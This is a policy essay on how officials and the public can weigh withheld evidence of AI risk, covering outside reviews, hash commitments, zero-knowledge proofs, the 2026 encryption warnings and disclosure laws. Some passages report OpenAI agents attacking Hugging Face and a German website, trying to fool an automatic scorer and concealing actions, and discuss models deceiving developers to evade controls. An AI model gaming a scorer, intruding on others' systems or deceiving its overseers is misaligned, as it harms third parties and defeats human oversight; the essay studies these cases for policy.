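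Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 20% chance that the redactions in a safety report hide something serious. A reviewer clears harmless redactions 95% of the time and mistakenly clears serious ones 10% of the time. If the reviewer clears these redactions, her estimate falls to about 3%. But if the reviewer softens its criticism so that the developer will invite it back, it might clear serious redactions half the time, and its clearance would then lower her estimate only to about 12%.

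The veto matters most when no review appears. If the developer blocks every unfavourable review and nobody knew that one was under way, outsiders learn nothing. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. Using the figures for the frank reviewer, the policymaker should raise their estimate from 20% to about 82% if an announced review does not appear. Announcing a review in advance therefore removes much of the developer's benefit from vetoing it.

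METR's August investigation shows that the worry about outside reviewers softening their reports is realistic. OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the researchers describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It also commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The researchers wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Their unusual candor about this influence makes the report more credible, but the influence itself is a reason to trust the report less.

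METR said that its policy is to refuse payment for such assessments, which removes one conflict of interest. OpenAI gave it free use of its models, but this is a smaller concern than the monetary value suggests, since the researchers used it for the investigation. METR's dependence on access is a bigger concern, because only a handful of companies have frontier models for it to examine, while a financial auditor who loses one client can find another.

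### What the Hugging Face investigators could examine

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, why, and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers did not investigate whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. An official deciding whether a similar incident could become a catastrophe would need answers to most of the questions the researchers did not investigate.

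According to The Decoder, METR had already listed requirements for a thorough investigation, including running every model involved, reproducing the behavior in similar situations, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The researchers got extensive records and spoke with staff, but they could not run the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

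OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers noted that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI eventually invited them back and supplied a much larger set chosen by a simpler rule. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to the record of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had left out the agents behind 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have had more than a 99% chance of including at least one of those messages. But OpenAI had also supplied the messages, so the test could not detect agents whose records and messages were both left out.

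The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation. The researchers found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They saw no clear case of it lying but were not confident they would have noticed one.

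They concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The second finding is among the most relevant to misalignment, but it deserves less confidence than the number of messages because an overly charitable AI assistant would distort it the most.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. The outside researchers had not seen it and did not check its claims, so their report does not endorse it. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The joint report describes those instructions only in general terms.

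### Hash commitments

A reviewer vouches for a document that others cannot read. A developer can make a hash commitment without a reviewer, but it proves only that the developer had a particular document by a particular date.

A hash function is a public formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, the fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its fingerprint, or to find two texts with the same one. A developer could use this as follows:

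1. In March, it writes "Our model found a flaw in the login page of program X" and adds a long random string of characters.
2. It computes the fingerprint of the sentence and the random string together, and publishes only the fingerprint.
3. In June, after the program's maker has repaired the flaw, it publishes the sentence and the random string.
4. Anyone can now compute the fingerprint again. If it matches the one from March, the developer must have had that exact sentence in March.

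The random string prevents guessing. Without it, an attacker could compute the fingerprint of the same sentence naming each of 10,000 well-known programs and find the match in less than a second. A random 128-bit string multiplies the number of possibilities by about 3 × 10³⁸.

This method suited Anthropic in April 2026, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a model whose discoveries were mostly still too dangerous to publish. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of software flaws, with one fingerprint for each finding. It publishes only the fingerprint and a date before it notifies the software's maintainers, then adds more detail as the finding moves towards full disclosure. Sceptics who suspect that the Mythos warning was marketing can eventually check the ledger's entries.

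Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint or first listed it. The cryptography proves only that the document existed by the time somebody outside the company first saw the fingerprint. A copy of the fingerprint saved by a web archive or a newspaper is therefore better evidence of the date than the ledger's entry.

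A fingerprint also doesn't show whether a finding is true or serious. The fingerprint of an invented flaw looks just like that of a flaw that could shut down a hospital. Readers can tell which it is only after the developer reveals the text and the software's maintainers or other experts examine it. A match shows only that nobody altered the document. The American intelligence agencies' 2002 estimate on Iraq was wrong, but it would still have matched its fingerprint if they had published one.

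A dishonest developer could also publish many commitments and reveal only the flattering ones. To appear to have predicted the results of ten pass-or-fail tests, it could commit to each of the 1,024 possible combinations and later open only the correct one. A single ledger makes this harder to hide because readers can count the entries the developer never opens. If a developer listed 1,000 flaws and revealed only 600 over several years, readers would have good reason to ask about the other 400. Some might have been too hard to repair, but others might have been false alarms.

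Developers could add hash commitments to outside review with almost no extra effort. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and dropped two significant objections in response to the March version. If Anthropic published a hash of each full version that a reviewer reads, anyone who later obtained the unredacted text could confirm which version it was. A company that briefed lawmakers could do the same with its slides, to show later that it had not rewritten its warning.

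### Zero-knowledge proofs

A hash commitment becomes informative only when its owner reveals the document, whereas a zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that a claim is true without ever revealing the evidence.

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Her friend Ben, who is red-green colour-blind, suspects that they are the same colour. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Then he shows them to her and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are different colours, Anna can always tell. If they are the same, she has to guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he has not learned which ball is red.

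Ben would struggle to convince anyone else. A sceptic who watched a video of the game could suspect that he and Anna had agreed on the swaps beforehand. A lawmaker who has seen a private demonstration has much the same problem convincing others. Cryptographers avoid this problem by having a hash function choose the challenges instead of Ben. The person making the proof cannot practically control those choices, so she can publish the proof as a file that anyone can check.

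Google published a proof of this kind in March 2026. Its researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. They said that one version of the attack would need at most about 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million operations of an especially resource-intensive type. Mathematicians normally settle such claims by showing their work. Anthropic did so with its lattice results, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), and Google had published its own earlier work of this kind in full, according to Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto*. This time Google withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions a quantum computer would follow, because it feared that attackers might use them.

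Google did not want to make the claim without evidence either. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* argues that unsubstantiated estimates can themselves damage a cryptocurrency, because its value depends partly on public confidence.

The proof relies on an ordinary computer program that checks a circuit and measures its size. Google ran the program on its secret circuit and used software from Succinct, a company that sells proof technology, to prove that the run produced the stated result. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit. Symbolic Software (2026) called this a reasonable use of the technique for a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

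Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to show a more efficient circuit than Google's on every measure. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company's engineers had exploited mistakes in Google's code and had made no advance in quantum computing. Google repaired the code, and Trail of Bits said that the scientific claims were unaffected. But for those two weeks, a valid-looking proof could have supported a false claim. With a zero-knowledge proof, reviewers don't have to trust Google's description of its circuit, but someone still has to check the program that defines what the proof means. Hostile outsiders can at least examine that program, which they could not do with a classified annex.

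The proof also doesn't establish Google's headline conclusion that early quantum computers could break a key in as little as nine minutes. It covers the size of the circuit, which is a mathematical fact, but the time depends on how fast and reliable those machines turn out to be, and nobody has built one yet.

PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had reproduced and improved on the hidden circuits by June. Their work supported Google's claim more directly than the proof had, because people could see how such an attack worked. It also suggests that withholding the method delayed others by only about two months. Announcing that a better circuit existed may have encouraged others to look for one, as Bostrom's account of idea hazards would predict.

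### Claims that no one can state formally

A zero-knowledge proof requires a program that could check the claim if it were given the secret. For example, a program can check that a secret circuit has at most a certain number of parts by counting them. But a program can't check whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. That would take novices, a laboratory and several months, and the answer would depend on who the novices were and what counted as help.

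Suppose a developer ran a secret trial and put the results in a spreadsheet. Without revealing any rows, it could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that, according to the spreadsheet, people with AI succeeded twice as often as people without it. But the proof would cover only the arithmetic, so it would work equally well if the developer had invented every participant. To know that the trial took place and that the tasks resembled weapon-making, an official would still need a reviewer who had been there or seen the records.

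Software flaws fall between these cases. A program can test whether a particular input makes a particular version of another program reveal a password. So in principle, a developer could prove that it had a working attack on widely used software before anyone repaired the flaw, while showing the attack only to the maintainers. For a model like Mythos, such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a fingerprint because it would establish that the flaw was real. But like a patch, it would not reveal the false leads or the human help behind the finding.

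Claims about misalignment are the hardest to express in a form that a program could check, because nobody has formally defined "this model would try to harm people if it could." METR and Anthropic had the same documents and still disagreed about how strongly good behavior in tests indicated good intentions, and more cryptography would not have settled that disagreement. Officials have to rely on people's judgment for such claims, so the terms of reviewers' access matter more than the mathematics.

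| Means | What it can establish | To whom | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | That someone outside the company has read hidden material and what they concluded | Anyone who trusts the reviewer | The reviewer's skill and frankness; whether the developer handed over everything relevant; any control it had over the text |
| Hash commitment | That an exact document existed by the time outsiders saw its fingerprint | Anyone, once the owner reveals the document | Whether the contents are true or serious; what is in commitments that the owner never opens |
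| Zero-knowledge proof | That a formally stated claim is true | Anyone who can run the checking software | That the software has no mistakes; that the formal claim corresponds to a real danger |

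## Official warnings that do not state the finding

Governments sometimes warn the public about a danger and recommend a response while keeping the finding behind the warning secret. They rarely offer a hash commitment or a zero-knowledge proof, so people have to judge the warning by its source and the response it recommends. For example, in the American encryption warning of December 2026, officials gave detailed public advice but would not name the encryption that AI companies had found a way to weaken.

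Most of the internet relies on public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys that keep messages private, and to sign messages so that recipients can tell who sent them. The usual methods are RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, although nobody has built one. In August 2024 NIST published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

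### Rumours, a review group and four papers

Anthropic privately showed its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Ten days later, *Nature* ran a story speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough, Knodel recounts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson then wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Speculation continued despite his reassurance, including a rumour that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could defeat RSA. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said no public information confirmed the rumour, Otto (2026) reported in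 *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

On 29 November Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and some readers took it as a hint that Anthropic was about to announce something. Weis replied that the group was independent and that he was not announcing anything, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

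The group has 21 academic and industry cryptographers, serving in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a break in encryption, tell the people it affects, and prepare for the next one. Otto noted that their website did not explain how they choose incidents, how they will publish findings, or whether they have any formal authority. Like METR, they can read an unpublished result and tell the public how serious it is, but only if its holder shows it to them.

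Anthropic had done so, and on 30 November it published four papers. One described a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. To illustrate, suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n¹⁰⁰. The new attack is faster once n passes about 1,000, but at n = 500 it takes about 10¹¹⁹ times as many steps.

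The review group published its assessment the same day. It estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have reached only a 36-digit number. The group expected researchers to improve the attack, but recommended that organisations keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic said the result had somewhat lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, and that the other three papers had raised its confidence in a less efficient type.

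Cryptocurrency businesses had been especially nervous, because anyone who can forge a signature can spend the owner's coins. In the week before the papers came out, the Ethereum Foundation doubled its protocol security team and called AI a more urgent risk than quantum computing. By 30 November, people expected the papers to be about lattices, but Anthropic had not yet released them. That day Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the affair "a complete NOTHINGBURGER that scared a bunch of people for no reason", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, publicly reassured cryptocurrency holders before the release. The day after the release, he asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me" and allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle".

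His complaint is fair, since Anthropic could have withheld the mathematics and still announced that it had a theoretical result about lattices that threatened no system in use. But the secrecy lasted only two weeks and ended with papers that any specialist can check.

### Two statements in one day

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of National Security Systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the central passage, which says that "frontier SI companies" (SI, or super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI) had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agency wrote that this, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented a "significant threat"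 to systems protecting sensitive information.

The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) issued a joint statement confirming that companies had disclosed discoveries. But the agencies' "current assessment", reached in consultation with those companies, was that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. The agencies did not name the affected encryption or give a timetable.

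Late that night, eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) urged organisations to adopt the new standards as soon as possible. They gave up little by endorsing a policy the government already had, so the endorsement is weak evidence of how serious the finding was. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, went further on X. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* quotes him: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." When asked what was vulnerable, he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was.

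NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued no statement until 3 December, and that statement named no algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observed that NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards in light of the research Anthropic had reported, but did not seem to address the private disclosures. He understood that the people who knew the finding were sworn to secrecy and risked being cut off from further information if they spoke. The cryptographers best placed to reassure the public, or to warn it with good reason, therefore could not comment.

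### What outsiders worked out

The Register reported that American agencies confirmed AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in use, and that British cybersecurity officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The British officials may have learned of the discovery from the Americans or the companies, so their confirmation may not be independent.

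Some news reports assumed that the NSA's warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery, but declined to say which companies had made it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Public evidence supports the official's account. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the NSA referred to companies in the plural and left its recommendation of lattice-based standards unchanged. The NSA would be unlikely to urge a quick move to those standards if it were worried about lattices.

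Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, tried to identify the discovery from the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should find and mark as unapproved. The list included 256-bit elliptic curves, such as the very common P-256, and the EdDSA signature method, but not RSA. He concluded that those curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that an ordinary computer could carry out the attack.

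The security specialist Ryan Hurst replied that the NSA had already dropped P-256 in 2015, without anyone confirming an attack on it. P-256 would therefore probably have been on the list even without a new discovery, so its presence is very weak evidence of one. The inclusion of EdDSA is harder to explain. The NSA also suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought RSA in general was broken. Prince's advice to assume the worst about RSA may have been a precaution rather than a report of what he had heard.

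Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but he warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. To them, a system is broken if an attack takes fewer steps than its designers promised. The best known ordinary attack on P-256 takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, an attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years, while one that needed 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. A cryptographer could call P-256 broken in either case, but only the second attack would put bank accounts at risk.

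The browser maker Mozilla also understood that there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, though nobody had told it the details. But Mozilla and Schneier's source may each have read Valsorda, so all three accounts may rest on the same inference from one list.

A company that could break P-256 with little computation could convince sceptics without a zero-knowledge proof, by forging a signature for a test key they had chosen. The forgery would show that the attack worked without revealing how, but it would also tell every hostile government which system to study and that a practical attack existed. Officials had the same reason not to name the algorithm, although by 4 December so many people had guessed P-256 that withholding the name probably protected much less than it had two days earlier.

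### Whether both statements can be true

The two statements are compatible, although reporters described them as conflicting. A threat that is not both immediate and widespread may still be one or the other. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla assumed that rich states might now be able to break at least one common system, which would be an "immediate but narrow threat" to a few valuable targets. Both statements would be true in that case. They would also be true if every bank's encryption had a weakness that nobody could exploit for ten years.

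Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the agencies were "answering different questions". Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the means. Suppose a ministry needs its messages to stay secret for 10 years and will take 4 years to replace its encryption. A message sent on the last day before the change must stay secret until year 14, so an attack that arrives at any time before then is a problem for the ministry, even if there is no immediate threat.

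The NSA was also advising a different audience, people who guard military secrets, which reasonably call for more caution than an online shop's data. But none of these explanations shows how serious the new finding was. The NSA described the finding and quantum computing together as a single "significant threat", and nearly all of that threat could have come from quantum computers.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories, which set a strategic priority and did not declare an emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Their advice not to panic was sound, but the lack of public evidence is a poor reason for it, because outside experts would also have seen no evidence if the companies had found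 a serious attack and kept it secret.

### How little the secret had to support

The government had been recommending the same change for years. In August 2023 the NSA, CISA and NIST advised organisations to prepare because adversaries might collect encrypted data and break it later (NSA, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2023). When NIST released the standards a year later, the mathematician leading the project urged administrators to start integrating them "immediately" (FedScoop, *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*). In June 2026 the government gave its most important systems until 2030 to change how they agree on keys and until 2031 to change their signatures. New equipment for National Security Systems had to meet the NSA's post-quantum requirements from 1 January, 30 days after the warning (The Free Press Journal, *AI Fear*).

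An action threshold is the cost of a measure divided by the loss it would avoid. Suppose that moving to the new encryption by 2030 would cost a bank $20 million and would avoid a $200 million loss if somebody could break the old encryption after that. The threshold is 10%. If the bank already thinks there is a 15% chance of a capable quantum computer in time to cause that loss, it should switch even if it believes the NSA invented the secret finding.

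Suppose that finishing in six months would cost the bank another $60 million, and would avoid a separate $200 million loss only if somebody could break the encryption before 2030. Rushing would be worth the money only if the chance of that were above 30%. Quantum computers alone probably do not justify so high an estimate, so the bank would need to know what the companies had found. Soghoian feared a repeat of the Y2K upgrade without the years of planning and testing, and warned that rushed changes could take down important systems.

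The finding could also change the order of the work. The government planned to replace key agreement methods before signatures because a spy can store a message now and decrypt it later, whereas a forged signature only works while people still trust the key. If an ordinary computer can already forge signatures, that order is wrong, and an administrator who follows it could spend years on key agreement while signatures remain forgeable. Xataka cites a test of 40 well-known websites in which 37 already used post-quantum encryption to agree on keys, but none used post-quantum signatures, and 16 signed with P-256.

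Moving to new encryption also has risks. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. In July 2026 the designers of one candidate, HAWK, withdrew it after Anthropic's model found an improved attack. One way to reduce the risk is to use a hybrid of an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. If the old method had a 20% chance of being broken and the new one 5%, and the two were independent, the chance of both being broken would be 1%.

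An organisation can act on a warning without knowing the secret, as Mozilla did. It sped up a change it had already planned, and Firefox will favour a larger elliptic curve over P-256 where a website cannot use post-quantum encryption. The second step has almost no drawbacks and is useful if the rumour about P-256 is true. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes similarly modest steps in the NSA's advice, such as listing where an organisation uses encryption and updating its web servers.

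Many organisations had ignored the recommendation even though it was already well supported. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies were on course to make the change in time. An alarming announcement may get a budget approved where a sensible one did not, so the secret finding could be useful for getting attention even if it was weak as evidence. Officials should not treat compliance as proof that people trust secret warnings, since a company could have followed this one while disbelieving it.

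### Requests about AI that pass the same test

A policymaker can test any request based on withheld evidence by asking whether she would still grant it if the secret claim were false. Several common requests about AI pass fairly easily.

| Request | Public reason for it | What the secret evidence would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Repair software flaws within hours | Criminals already exploit unrepaired flaws | Which systems to repair first |
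| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | A buyer could misuse it without AI | How strict the screening should be |
| Confine AI agents and record what they do | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Whether current controls are enough |
| Test models before release | UK AISI's published results | Which results should block a release |
| Halt the release of a class of models | Arguments and forecasts that experts dispute | Whether the danger is likely and close enough to justify the cost |

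The first two requests are most like the change of encryption, because they also protect against people who use no AI. The third and fourth have no such independent purpose, but public evidence supports them. Other dangers give the least reason for a halt, and a halt would require the most sacrifice, so a secret finding would have to be much more convincing to justify it. Some people support a halt on public arguments alone. An official who finds those arguments insufficient should ask for access to the evidence, or for an independent test, before relying on a secret finding.

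Measures against misalignment are harder to justify in this way than measures against misuse. Hospitals need working computers and public health agencies need to detect outbreaks regardless of AI, but few people would have a reason other than AI risk to study whether a model hides its intentions. Keeping AI agents out of systems they should not use is an exception, because the same controls also stop human intruders.

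A developer with alarming evidence about hacking that it cannot publish will probably achieve more by asking for faster repairs than by asking officials to believe a frightening number. But it may then ask only for what is easy to grant. If the threat calls for a halt, a long list of sensible precautions could leave officials feeling that they have dealt with it.

### Britain's published assessment of 2023

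The British government tried a more open approach in October 2023. A week before hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it published its own analysis of the risks, including *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, a short paper that drew on the work of the intelligence agencies. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called publishing the analysis highly unusual.

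In that paper, officials judged that AI was more likely to make existing threats worse than to create new ones. They expected the most likely and most damaging effects before 2025 to be digital, such as hacking, fraud and impersonation. They also warned that AI could help violent groups learn how to carry out attacks, including attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A companion paper from the Government Office for Science dealt with misalignment. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems that people failed to control, but added that many experts thought this very unlikely.

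The government did not publish the intelligence reports behind these judgments, so readers could not check how well the evidence supported them. Some experts doubted that the technology would develop as fast as predicted. More than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit neglected people whom AI was already harming. Sunak himself said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk of losing control of AI. In the same speech he announced the safety institute that later tested Mythos and Astra. The institute was fairly cheap, and he could defend it without relying on secret evidence because its purpose was to find out whether the worries were justified.

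At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Diplomats were already negotiating the declaration before the assessment appeared, so the assessment probably contributed only a little to it.

Critics could dispute specific claims, for example by arguing that officials had ranked the dangers in the wrong order or overrated the help that terrorists would get. Because the forecasts ended in 2025, anyone can now compare them with what happened. Nobody can check the NSA's warning of a "significant threat" this way, because it gives no date or probability and so fits almost any outcome.

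The British task was easier because officials were describing broad trends and had no single flaw to hide. But the American agencies could have used part of the same method by publishing their estimate of how likely a criminal group or foreign state was to be able to use the discovery before 2028. An attacker could not have learned from that estimate which curve to study, and a bank could have compared it directly with its threshold for rushing.

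## Laws that let officials see the evidence

A legislature can pass a law that makes developers show officials evidence the public cannot see, without waiting for a developer to share it or for an agency to publish an estimate. Such a law costs companies money, so its supporters still have to show that there is enough evidence of danger to justify demanding more.

### How much proof a law needs

*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, calls the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but says the consequences may be catastrophic or even existential. It asks how the Legislature should weigh such risks. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) had called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, which they wrote with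 advisers from 30 countries. Officials who act early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to prevent the harm.

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers. It also pointed out that health officials rely heavily on trials, while economic officials are more willing to use theory and forecasts. This difference matters for AI catastrophes because nobody can run a trial of one.

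*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to calls for a high standard of proof. It argues that legislators who insist on strong evidence before regulating will tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have never happened. AI companies also hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used similar demands for proof to delay regulation. The paper concludes that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks, and it lists 15 ways to do this, including registers of models, outside assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

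The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want laws that produce evidence. As the earlier worked example showed, an official may find an independent test worth paying for before she has enough evidence to justify an expensive measure. If she had to prove the threat first, she would never order the test.

Sceptics have a good argument against going further. Companies and voters who will bear the burden of a rule cannot rebut evidence that only officials have read. Confidential results can also have basic flaws. Anthropic's 2023 biology study, for example, had no comparison group. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents the leading developers had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe, but it is a fair reason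 to ask for public proof before halting an industry.

The argument is weaker against a right of access, which is far less burdensome than a halt. But an office that collects reports on models' worst failures becomes a target for spies, and governments do lose secrets. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken the records of 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for background checks. A law that lets officials collect evidence also leaves open which findings would justify a ban and which would justify repealing the law.

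In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He did so partly because he wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose information.

### What developers must already show

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the full text for five years but do not have to send it to the state.

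Developers must also report serious incidents directly to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. These summaries are one of the few ways the law lets officials learn about models that nobody outside a company has used. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. Officials may forward incident reports to the Legislature but do not have to. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

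SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest mistakes. In the terms used earlier, this adds a lying cost to some cheap talk, but the cost is low. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so one fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

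New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand documents and fine companies that give incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company has complied, the Commission's AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code.

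The right to ask questions is valuable because a developer may not know what it has left out. Anthropic found the mistake in its account of Opus 4's training only after METR asked a follow-up question, so an official limited to reading the company's reports would have missed it.

| Law | Who receives the evidence | Whether legislators see it | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | An annual summary without names; individual reports if officials forward them | The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
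| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office and experts the Commission appoints | Members of the European Parliament have no right to the files | Demand answers, test the model, fine the company, or restrict or withdraw the model |

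Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Tam describes them as compliance audits, and a developer could pass such an audit by faithfully following a poor safety plan. An early draft of a federal bill would also have had auditors judge whether the plan was adequate and report to CAISI, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. State attorneys general could have requested every report.

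### Which incidents count

A duty to report incidents covers only what the law defines as an incident. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials had learned of the hack weeks earlier and "kept it under wraps".

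OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hacking a stranger's website fits none of these if the agents hurt no one and don't deceive their developer.

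The federal AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, has a different gap. It would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have required a report of that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

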